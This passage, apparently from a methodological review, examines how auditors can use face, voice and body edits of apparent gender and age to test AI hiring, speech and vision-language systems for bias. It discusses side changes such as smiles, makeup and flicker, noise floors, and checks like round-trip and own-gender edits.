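Text-guided editors can also fail in two opposite ways when the instruction mentions gender. In *FAME*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave several editors prompts such as "a male teacher is playing tennis". Some results ignored the specified gender, while others had missing actions, ghost images or jerky movement. They attribute the ignored instructions to the way these editors share information between frames to keep the video consistent, which can weaken the link between the words and the picture. An ignored instruction can make a biased predictor look fair, as a suppressed beard edit does in a photograph.

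A different approach handles appearance and movement separately. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva (2026) replace a speaker's face to protect privacy, then use the original video to animate the new face with the same pose and expression. They keep gender and age the same, but an auditor could use the same animation step on a face of another apparent gender. Also animating the unedited face from that video would give both versions similar animation artefacts.

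### Causally steered video editing

*Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (Spyrou, Vlontzos and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to decide what a video edit should change. In the graph, age and gender each affect beards and baldness. GPT-4 receives the graph and a short description of the person in the source video, and writes a new description for the edit. Changing the gender in "He is young, he has a beard" gives "She is young", with no mention of a beard. A text-guided editor then produces a video from the new description.

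Next, a vision-language model checks one frame of the result. If the requested change isn't visible, the model generates a critique of the description, a language model rewrites it, and the editor runs again, for up to two rounds of rewriting. When the target is a beard or baldness, the rewritten description leaves out age and gender so that the editor can produce combinations that are unlikely under the graph, such as a bearded woman.

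The researchers tested this on the first 24 frames of 67 face videos, about one second of each at ordinary frame rates. They ran three editors with the first description and again with the steered one. To check each edit, a separate vision-language model answered multiple-choice questions about a frame. The last column gives a perceptual distance, where a lower number means the video stayed closer to the source.

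| Editor and description | Correct age | Correct gender | Correct beard | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLATTEN, first | 59.7% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 0.161 |
| FLATTEN, steered | 73.1% | 80.6% | 58.2% | 0.179 |
| TokenFlow, first | 67.2% | 83.6% | 38.8% | 0.227 |
| TokenFlow, steered | 94.0% | 91.0% | 76.1% | 0.253 |
| Tune-A-Video, first | 52.9% | 98.5% | 41.2% | 0.320 |
| Tune-A-Video, steered | 82.4% | 98.5% | 67.6% | 0.370 |

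Steering made the age and beard edits succeed much more often, but it also increased the distance from the source by 11–16%. The choice of editor involves a larger trade-off. FLATTEN failed to change gender in a quarter of cases. Tune-A-Video almost always changed it, but even without steering, its videos were twice as far from the source as FLATTEN's.

The method checks age, gender, beards and baldness, but not expression, gaze or head movement. A judging model that sees only one frame cannot detect that a smile starts late or a nod has disappeared. In one example, the request was to make an old woman look young. The judging model was instructed not to describe or alter expression, and it suggested "A woman in her early twenties". But the rewritten description read "A woman in her early 20s with vibrant expression". An interview scorer could well give the livelier expression a higher score,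 which an auditor would then attribute to youth.

### Cues that the edit leaves behind

Even if an edit preserves every movement, the voice may still signal the original gender. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) tested language models that process speech directly, and found that they associated stereotyped traits and professions with speakers according to the gender their voices suggested. Suppose a hiring system takes up to 0.10 off a candidate's score in proportion to how strongly the face and voice suggest a woman, with the face counting for 30% and the voice for 70%. Editing only a man's face would then lower his score by 0.03, and the auditor would miss most of the effect. Checking the picture for unwanted changes would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't involve any.

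The body can have the same effect. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) replaces whole people in videos with different people who perform the same actions. The instructions to the generator always specify the other gender, but the new person often keeps the original gender presentation because the outline of the old body guides the new one. In one example, two women received new faces and clothes but still looked like women.

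They also measured how well recognition software could match people in the edited videos to the originals. After a face-only edit of one set of videos, a system that matches people by their whole appearance found the right person 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% without the edit. For software that recognizes people by their walk, the rate fell from 83.0% to 76.6%. With whole-body replacement, the rates were 24.5% for appearance and 42.6% for walk, still far above the 2% expected by chance. These figures show how much information about a person remains when only the face changes, although they measure identity rather than gender.

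Gestures and other nonverbal behaviour may also indicate gender. *How gender shapes public speaking in virtual reality* describes a test for this, based on 330 talks by 55 people, in which a classifier learns to predict a speaker's gender from nonverbal behaviour alone. An auditor could train such a classifier on unedited interviews and run it on the edited ones.

As with makeup and hair length, whether leftover gestures are a fault depends on the audit's question. The gestures should stay if the auditor wants to know how the system treats a man's exact performance when a woman appears to give it.

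### When the face and the voice disagree

A predictor may also respond to the combination of a feminine face and a deep voice, even if it has no objection to either. Suppose the auditor can edit the face and the voice separately, and the hiring system gives these scores:

| | Man's voice | Woman's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Man's face | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Woman's face | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Editing only the face lowers the score by 0.13, but editing both lowers it by 0.05. The two matching combinations average 0.685 and the two mismatched ones 0.595, so a mismatch lowers the score by 0.09 on average. An auditor who edited only the face would report a gender penalty more than twice as large as the gap between a man and a woman whose cues match.

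The tools for such a grid exist. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people detect fake videos, varied the picture and the sound independently. It used one program to swap faces, another to fit the lips to new speech, and a third to make the voice sound like someone else's while keeping the words and timing. Converting a voice can also cause unintended changes, such as a flatter tone or an audible artefact, so the matched pair might still differ in more than the intended attribute.

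What counts as a mismatch is also disputed. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) argue in *You Have a Face for Radio* that gender does not strictly determine how people sound, and that a model that reacts to a perceived mismatch shows another kind of bias. On that view, the 0.09 in the example is a finding about the hiring system, because some applicants have voices that a listener would not expect from their faces. The auditor should still report it separately from the effect of looking like a woman.

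### The same speech with different faces

Nachesa and colleagues tested whether a speaker's face affects speech recognition models that use video as well as sound. They took photographs of 500 people with neutral expressions, 50 women and 50 men from each of five ethnic groups. They also chose 150 English recordings, 50 each with Indian, UK and US accents. They paired every face with every recording and used lip-sync software to animate the mouths, which produced 75,000 videos. They then made a second version of each video with a babble of background voices.

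They ran the videos through mWhisper-Flamingo, a specialized speech model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken. The table shows the largest gap in this rate between groups of faces for any of the three accents, in percentage points.

| Model and sound | Women's and men's faces | Combinations of gender and ethnicity |
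|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo, clear | 1.34 | 4.05 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo, noisy | 1.45 | 3.95 |
| Gemini, clear | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| Gemini, noisy | 0.51 | 2.73 |

The gap of 4.05 points was between Indian men's and Asian men's faces, paired with recordings of Indian-accented speech. For comparison, mWhisper-Flamingo's average error rate on those recordings was 24.1%. The largest gap between combined groups was statistically significant in eight of the 12 combinations of model, accent and noise level. The gap between women's and men's faces was significant in only two, both with mWhisper-Flamingo, which made more errors with men's faces.

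Each group of faces is paired with the same recordings, so accent, wording and sound quality cannot explain the gaps. In a collection of natural videos, the women and men would also say different things into different microphones. However, the design does not control for other visual differences, because the groups consist of different people rather than edited versions of the same person. The groups may differ in features such as facial hair or in how well the lip-sync software works on them.

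To check whether the lip-sync caused the bias, the researchers repeated the test with motionless faces. Gaps between groups remained, so the researchers conclude that the bias does not depend on the lip-sync. But with clear sound, the pattern of errors changed. When the lips moved, mWhisper-Flamingo made the most errors on Indian faces for two of the three accents. When the faces were motionless, it made the fewest errors on Indian faces for all three. The faces affect transcription even without lip movement, but the animation seems to influence which group gets the most errors.

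Evidence is mixed on how closely the synthetic videos resemble real ones. Real video helps speech recognition in noise, so realistic synthetic video should help too. With Indian-accented speech in noise, adding the lip-synced video reduced Gemini's error rate from 43.1% to 39.2% but raised mWhisper-Flamingo's from 49.9% to 58.3%. The lip-sync software animates only the mouth, so the jaw and head do not move naturally with the speech.

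The researchers chose not to balance the recordings by the speaker's gender, partly because many speakers had not stated one. If most of the voices were men's, they would mismatch the women's faces more often, even though every face is paired with the same sound. A gap between the results for women's and men's faces could then be partly a response to the mismatch.

### Flicker between frames

An editor that redraws each frame slightly differently makes the face flicker. Interview scorers often use the range or standard deviation of facial movements, so flicker around the eyebrows or mouth could register as livelier expression or nervousness.

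Flicker is surprisingly hard to measure. A simple method compares the average colour of neighbouring frames. For a video with $T$ frames, where $\mu_c(t)$ is the average of colour channel $c$ in frame $t$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{3(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{c}\left|\mu_c(t+1)-\mu_c(t)\right|,$$

summed over red, green and blue. *From Retouched Images to Paired Videos* (2026) points out that this mixes real movement with flicker. A frozen video gets a perfect score of zero, and local changes that leave the average colours the same do not count at all. An editor that suppresses an applicant's gestures could therefore look better than one that preserves them.

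*FluentAvatar* (2025) avoids counting speech and head movement as flicker by measuring only the background. That works for judging the stability of a whole generated video, but it could miss even severe flicker in an edit confined to the face. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues instead estimate how each part of the picture moves, shift the next frame back accordingly, and measure the difference that remains. They then subtract the source video's own value, since natural videos also vary in lighting and blur. On one set of videos, the excess was 0.0088 for an editor that treats every frame separately and 0.0011 for their own, which generates the frames together.

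In an age edit, the apparent age itself can drift from frame to frame. *Video Face Re-Aging* (2023) introduced two measures for this. One compares an age classifier's results on neighbouring frames. The other tracks the wrinkles at the corners of the eyes and the folds between the nose and mouth, areas that also move when people smile and talk.

### Measuring behaviour before and after an edit

Few published studies measure expression, head pose or gaze before and after an edit of apparent gender or age, and few audit personality, emotion or interview scoring with edited videos. Haut (2022) proposed an experiment for human viewers that has the design such an audit would need. It uses two mock interviews with identical questions and answers, in which only the applicant's apparent race differs. Kim, Sandhaus and Fussell (2023), in *VR Job Interview Using a Gender-Swapped Avatar*, had recruiters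 evaluate people who took part in a virtual interview as an avatar of another gender, but the study had only eight participants. The avatar may also have affected how the applicants behaved, which an edit made after the interview cannot do.

The nearest measurement of facial movement comes from *Chehre* (2026), which transferred 2,400 recorded expressions to synthetic faces. It compared how points on the face moved in the original and the new video, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.958, where 1 means that the movements had the same pattern. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a movement. If $b_t$ is how far the corner of the mouth has moved from its resting position in frame $t$ of the original, and $b'_t$ is the same quantity after the edit, then an editor that halves every smile, so that $b'_t=0.5\,b_t$, still scores exactly 1. A better measure for an audit is

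$$k=\frac{\sum_t b_t\,b'_t}{\sum_t b_t^2},$$

which would be 0.5 in this case and 1 if the edit preserved the smile.

Chen, Thaqi and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for body pose. They edited 49 museum videos several times, changing only the description of the new person, and scored how well the body's position matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.754 with a neutral description, 0.691 with a description of the original person, and 0.663 with a description of someone of another gender, age group, build and skin tone in different clothes. Most of the drop came from describing a particular person at all, and changing the attributes added little. The result is only suggestive for gender, because the last edit also changed many other attributes and often failed to change gender presentation.

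A study of gender or age edits would record the strength of each facial movement, gaze direction, head rotation, and how far the lips open at each sound, for every frame of both versions. It would compare the size and timing of the movements as well as their averages. It should also include a composition test, in which the editor redraws the video without changing gender or age.

The edit could change the output of expression-recognition software even when the expression stays the same. An ageing edit adds lines around the eyes and mouth, where smiles also create folds, so the software may give the older face a higher smile score even if it moves in the same way. To distinguish this error from a real change in expression, researchers could track points such as the corners of the mouth and have people rate a sample of the videos.

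## How can auditors tell whether side changes explain a result?

The FOCUS dataset is a good case for this question because Chen and colleagues published many checks alongside it. It contains 480 portraits, made by editing 48 real photographs with Nano Banana Pro. They showed these portraits to five vision-language models in three tasks, which they call the REFLECT benchmark. Their checks cover expression, background and framing fairly well but reveal little about hair and makeup.

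### Three tasks with the same faces

The photographs show people in six occupations: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. In the first task, a model sees two versions of one photograph and picks the person who seems to earn more, be better educated, or be more comfortable to approach for directions. Chen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same person both times. This removed 19% of the comparisons overall and 35% for the question about approaching someone, mostly because the models refused to answer. In the second task, a model sees one portrait and chooses a salary bracket or an education level. In the third, it recommends a salary based on a portrait and a biography.

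The paired choices gave the clearest evidence of a gender effect. When the researchers resampled the photographs to estimate uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for the effect excluded zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. In the multiple-choice task, the interval excluded zero in only one of eight combinations, although all four models with usable answers put the male versions in higher salary brackets on average. In the third task, the overall gender gap in recommended salaries was not statistically significant for any of the three models with published results.

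GPT-5 tended to pick the male version as better educated when shown both versions together, but gave the female versions higher education levels when shown one picture at a time. Both tests used pictures from the same set, so side changes alone are unlikely to explain the reversal.

### Where the picture changed

Chen and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the pixels. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were concentrated on the face.

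But the area outside the face is usually much larger. If these figures are averages per pixel and the face fills 10% of the picture, the face contributes 0.1 × 0.141 = 0.014 to the overall average and the rest contributes 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.020. More than half of the total change would then lie outside the face. Some of it may be harmless noise from redrawing the picture, but some could be a new haircut. The editing prompt allowed hairstyle and accessories to change where the new face would otherwise look out of place. A different haircut would barely raise the outside average because hair takes up so little of a typical photograph.

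Within the face, the check cannot distinguish a softer jaw from lipstick or a smile. It provides good evidence against large changes to clothing or background, but weak evidence about everything else.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of hair and makeup more directly in a small pilot. They edited 12 of the photographs to show a man, a woman or an androgynous person, and this time prohibited changes to hairstyle, makeup, facial hair and accessories. In the salary question, the gap between the men and the androgynous faces was clear, but the gap between the men and the women was smaller and could have been zero. Styling may therefore cause part of the gap in the main results. The sample may also be too small to tell, since most of the multiple-choice gender gaps could have been zero even in the full dataset.

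### Expressions that drifted

To check for changes in expression, the researchers had a vision-language model label each portrait as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the portraits, the label differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. The researchers removed these portraits and repeated the paired question about whom the models would rather approach. The groups ranked in nearly the same order by win rate, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and their win rates changed by 0.069 on average.

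That makes changes of expression an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but a shift of 0.069 could still change a close result, such as by moving a group from winning 56% of its comparisons to winning fewer than half. The labels are coarse, so a faint smile that became a broad one would go unnoticed. The comparison is among edited versions, so a smile that the editor added to all ten would not count as drift.

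### Faces that match the body and faces that do not

A face-only edit can put a feminine face on a man's body, and a model might respond to the mismatch. To test this, Chen and colleagues split the multiple-choice results by whether the edited gender matched that of the person in the original photograph. The salary gap in favour of men was 11.2% where they matched, 14.8% where they did not, and 12.9% across all the portraits. Because the gap remained when the genders matched, mismatch cannot explain all of it.

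It would be wrong, though, to read the difference of 0.036 as the effect of mismatch. The matched set compares male faces in photographs of men with female faces in photographs of women. These are different people in different clothes, so this is a comparison of groups and no longer a counterfactual one. The mismatched set compares male faces in photographs of women with female faces in photographs of men. Let $g$ be the effect of having a male face and $b$ the effect of starting from a photograph of a man, with his build, clothes and pose. If the two effects add up, then

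$$g+b=0.112\qquad\text{and}\qquad g-b=0.148,$$

which gives $g=0.130$ and $b=-0.018$. The face effect is almost exactly the gap in the full set, and the photographs of men drew slightly lower salary estimates than the photographs of women.

These equations include no penalty for mismatch. If such a penalty lowers the estimate equally for both kinds of mismatched portrait, it cancels in the subtraction. The difference of 0.036 could also arise if the models penalized feminine faces on men's bodies more than masculine faces on women's bodies, or by chance, since there are only 48 photographs. Splitting the results by the gender of the person in the original photograph would be more informative, because a mismatch penalty widens the gap in favour of male faces in photographs of men and narrows it in photographs of women.

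### A second editor

If a result depends on side changes particular to one editor, another editor should give a different result. Chen and colleagues re-edited 12 of the photographs with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and repeated the multiple-choice task with three of the models. The table shows how often the gender gap within an occupation had the same direction with both editors, excluding ties.

| Model | Salary | Education |
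|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 50% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that their multiple-choice patterns are not artefacts of a single editor, and the overall spread of answers was similar with both editors. But results from the two editors would agree on the direction of the gender gap half of the time by chance, and the agreement is convincing only for GPT-5's salary answers and Qwen's education answers. With two photographs for each occupation, the disagreements may be noise, so the check doesn't establish whether the first editor distorted the results.

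Even perfect agreement between editors can mislead auditors, because editors trained on similar photographs may make the same side change. The three editors that Seo and colleagues tested all lightened people's skin. AI judges gave them average scores of 3.70, 3.51 and 3.52 on a scale where 3 means no change. An auditor who compared only these three would find that they agreed, and could attribute the effect of lighter skin to the requested edit.

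### Mirroring, cropping and the noise floor

Mirroring portraits left to right changed about 18% of the models' salary answers and 9% of their education answers, even though the flip should not affect either. The confidence interval for the salary figure is 11% to 28%, which implies a sample of only about 80 pictures, but even 11% is substantial.

This sets a noise floor for any count of changed answers. If a gender edit changed 20% of salary answers, an auditor who did not know the floor might report widespread discrimination, even though an irrelevant change alters nearly as many answers. Averages are less affected because accidental changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. In FOCUS, mirroring did not significantly change the differences between groups.

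Tighter crops, which removed more of the background, also changed some individual answers but not the direction of the group differences. This makes altered backgrounds a less likely explanation for those differences. Neither mirroring nor cropping can reveal side changes to the face, such as an added smile, because both leave those changes in the image.

Subtracting the floor from the share of changed answers does not give the size of the effect either. Suppose a hiring system's answers vary from run to run, and it invites an applicant in 50% of runs when he looks like a man and in 40% when he looks like a woman. Two runs on the man's picture disagree 50% of the time, and two runs on the woman's picture disagree 48% of the time, so the average floor is 49%. One run on each picture gives different answers 50% of the time. A penalty of ten percentage points has raised the count of changed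 answers by one point. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits of medical AI agents, gives the general rule:

$$\text{flip rate}-\text{average floor}=(p-p')^2,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the chances of a "yes" for the two versions. If the auditor measures the floor on the original picture alone, the flip rate can even fall below it when there is a real effect. Comparing the two invitation rates directly would reveal all ten points.

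Simulations in *Compared to What?* (2026) support the same conclusion. The study tests language models by swapping gendered words in a text about a patient, and argues that the effect should exceed that of a harmless rewording. At moderate effect sizes, comparing the model's answer probabilities case by case detected the effect reliably, while the flip rate hardly ever did. As a check, the study also asked the models whether the patient was male. As expected, swapping the gendered words changed the answer far more often than rewording did, in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for another.

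*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) measures a separate noise floor for each case. For every text in which it swapped a name or another cue, it also made 20 random word changes of the same length. An auditor of portraits could similarly make 20 control edits to each picture, such as slight changes of brightness or framing. The study's summary measure is less worth copying. It counts a case as a "win" if the targeted swap changed the answer and at least one of the 20 random changes did not, and it treats a win rate above 55% as a sign of systematic bias. The win rate therefore can't exceed the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the targeted swap changed the answer. A swap that changed 30% of the answers would not count as systematic bias even if the random changes altered none. It is better to compare the flip rates of the targeted and random changes.

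A noise floor accounts only for changes that have no consistent effect, however an auditor measures it. If the editor adds a smile to every woman, the effect of the smile will exceed the noise floor just as an effect of gender would.

### Editing a person to their own gender

An auditor can measure the effect of redrawing alone by asking the editor to make a man's portrait look like a man. Suppose the hiring system scores the original portrait 0.71, the redrawn man 0.68 and the version edited to look like a woman 0.58. Redrawing accounts for 0.03 of the 0.13 gap between the original and the woman, leaving 0.10.

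This is the composition test that Monteiro and colleagues proposed for editors, and developers still use it, for instance in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025). In an audit, the predictor's score should take the place of the distance between the pictures:

$$f\big(e(x,a,a)\big)-f(x).$$

Auditors can't judge how much a side change affects the score by how visible it is, because a blurred background may have no effect and an editing trace that nobody would notice may have a large one.

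Published portrait audits rarely, if ever, report this number. FOCUS comes close, since some of its ten versions of each photograph keep the person's own gender. But Chen and colleagues left the original photographs out of their evaluation, so the effect of redrawing is unknown. They compare edited men with edited women, which removes artefacts common to both but not the extra artefacts of a harder edit. Turning a man into a woman probably takes more redrawing than turning him into another man.

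The own-gender edit misses every side change that occurs only when gender changes, such as added makeup. It can also understate the artefacts of a diffusion editor. Xia and colleagues left own-gender edits out of their evaluation because their method gives a higher guidance weight to the attribute that changes, and these edits change none. An auditor editing a photo of a man should therefore use the same settings for the prompt "a man" as for "a woman".

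### Editing there and back

Auditors can use a round trip, editing a picture of a man to look like a woman and then back again, to see what changes the editing leaves behind. If the man's score goes from 0.71 to 0.58 and then to 0.67, the editing has a lasting effect of 0.04, and the scores of the two edited pictures differ by 0.09. Unlike an own-gender edit, the round trip includes the full change of gender, so it reveals artefacts that appear only when the editor has a lot to redraw.

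Portrait audits do not seem to have adopted the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used for text, although Xia and colleagues used round trips to assess their editor.

The method misses side changes that reverse, such as a smile that the editor adds for "woman" and removes for "man". It can also raise a false alarm when a bearded man comes back clean-shaven, because the lasting difference in score then includes the effect of the beard, which the auditor may regard as part of gender.

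### Editing the suspected feature alone

To test whether a smile explains the result, the auditor can add only a smile to the man's portrait and leave his apparent gender unchanged. A rise in the score from 0.71 to 0.77 would show that smiling raises his score by 0.06. The auditor should make the same edit to the woman's portrait, because a smile may affect one score more than the other.

Several published audits have used edits of this kind. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied hair length and skin tone separately from gender, in a grid containing every combination. In 2018, Muthukumar and colleagues changed only skin brightness and considered it too difficult to change a hairstyle without changing anything else. By 2024, Jung and colleagues could change the hairstyle alone with a diffusion model. For face recognition, *GANDiff FR* (2025) generates faces and then changes pose, lighting or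 expression, one at a time.

The weakness of this check is that editing a single feature can also change others. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, for example, beards also appeared. They criticize earlier studies for assuming that a generator can change one attribute at a time, which would require training photographs without correlations between attributes. Auditors should therefore inspect the single-feature edits as carefully as the gender edits.

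The editor also has to change the feature equally well on men and women. Newer editors may be better at this. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested a range of editors on 17 facial-hair instructions, such as adding a bushy beard, and found no clear tendency for them to perform better on men. However, two editors performed worse on women in celebrity photographs.

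Single-feature edits cannot reveal the effect of a feature that nobody thinks to test, such as the earrings that went unrated in the synthetic-face experiment. An automated search could find more features to test. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) shows vision-language models two pictures of a job candidate and asks which version they would hire, and what changes to the clothing, accessories or setting would have changed their choice. Another model uses the answers to write new editing instructions that keep the person's identity the same. A model's stated reasons may be wrong, but the next comparison tests whether the suggested edit changes the choice.

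### Several versions and several seeds

Most audits use one edited picture for each person and target group, so any accidental change in that picture can affect the result. Making several versions of each edit helps.

Auditors can compare versions of a photograph edited to different strengths, like the seven that Joo and Kärkkäinen made of each photograph. If the score falls steadily across the versions but a smile appears only in the last two, the smile cannot explain the earlier decline. But a side change that increases along with femininity, such as gradually heavier makeup, can produce the same steady decline as gender would.

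An auditor could also create edited versions that differ in style, such as a woman with short hair, a woman without makeup and a woman with glasses, and check whether the gap persists in all three. If it does, the features that varied between the versions are unlikely to explain it. A feature that all three share, such as smoother skin, could still explain it.

A diffusion editor starts from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. If the auditor uses different seeds for the male and female versions, the noise will also cause some of the differences between the pictures. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, recommend paired prompts with controlled seeds for fairness tests of generative models. They audited a text generator and measured how often it used stereotyped words about the group it treated worst. With the same prompts and five different seeds,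 the rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The rate varied more with the kind of text requested, from 4% to 23%.

Chen and colleagues tested a different source of randomness, the variation in the predictor's answers. They made one picture for each photograph and group, then repeated the multiple-choice questions five times. The racial gap in salary answers persisted, but some of the gender gaps could have been zero. This test shows how much the predictor's answers vary for a given picture, but not how much they would vary if the editor made the picture again.

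Using a single fixed seed removes random differences between versions but may hide a side change specific to that seed. If the seed happens to produce a broad smile whenever the prompt asks for a woman, the smile will recur every time the auditor repeats the edit. Auditors can reduce this risk by using the same set of seeds, say five, for every version and averaging the scores. Averaging doesn't remove side changes that the editor makes with every seed, which include most of those learned from photographs.

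### Information equivalence

All these checks require a choice of which features to examine. Dafoe and colleagues faced the same choice in survey experiments, where researchers change one detail of a written scenario. Their standard, information equivalence, requires that the change leave readers' beliefs about the background of the scenario as they were:

$$B_i(Z=1)=B_i(Z=0).$$

Here $Z$ is the version of the text and $B_i$ is what reader $i$ believes about some background feature.

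One study tested for side changes with 3,080 Americans who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They then answered questions about ten features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, such as its region, wealth and religion. These questions were placebo tests, which check for effects that ought to be zero. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten features. In another version, the text also stated the country's trade, alliances and military strength. The differences then shrank for those features and closely related ones, but stayed large for region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

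An editing prompt has the same limitation. The FOCUS prompt lists features to preserve, but it may not protect those it leaves out. Adding instructions can even make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if a scenario is set in the Middle East, readers infer more about a country's religion from whether it is a democracy than they otherwise would. Similarly, an editor that has to keep a man's short hair may add more makeup to make him look like a woman.

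Their criteria for a good placebo apply well to portraits. The feature should be one that the edit is likely to disturb, that affects the outcome, and that the attribute does not cause. Glasses meet all three criteria in many gender edits. They are correlated with gender in some collections of photographs, a hiring system may respond to them, and a person does not need to remove them to look like a woman. The colour of the wall behind the applicant is a weaker choice, because an edit would probably pass that test whether or not it was confounded. Passing a placebo test on glasses gives little assurance that the edit leaves other features, such as earrings, unchanged.

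For portraits, the requirement should apply only to what the picture shows, because anything a hiring system associates with a feminine face is part of the effect.

A failed placebo test does not by itself overturn a result. In the nuclear weapons study, readers were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the scenario, including one that largely removed the differences in background beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work out how large the bias could be and in which direction.

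### How large would the side change have to be?

Suppose that editing men to look like women raises a system's average score by 0.06, and that the edited women also smile more. Single-feature edits show that the score rises by 0.10 per unit of smile, where one unit is the step from a neutral face to a clear smile. To explain the whole gap, smiling would have to increase by

$$\frac{0.06}{0.10}=0.6\text{ units}$$

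on average. If the measured increase is 0.2 units, smiling explains 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, and 0.04 is left for gender or for other side changes.

Both inputs are estimates, so a careful auditor would repeat the calculation with the least favourable values. If the sensitivity could be as high as 0.15 and the increase as high as 0.3 units, smiling could explain up to 0.045, which is still less than 0.06. But the contributions of different features add up, so if makeup could explain another 0.02, the two together could account for the entire gap. The auditor also needs to know the direction of each change. If the edited women had smiled 0.2 units less than the original men, the true gap would be 0.08.

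The same reasoning gives a rough limit for FOCUS. Expression labels drifted in 12.1% of the portraits. If all of this drift made the male and female versions differ, the share with a given expression could differ between them by at most about 24 percentage points. To produce the 12.9% salary gap, a change of expression would then have to alter the estimated salary by about 0.129/0.24, or 54%. An effect that large is hard to believe, so visible changes between smiling, neutral and serious faces are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues did not measure how far hair, makeup or attractiveness differed between the male and female versions, so we cannot calculate a similar limit for those features.
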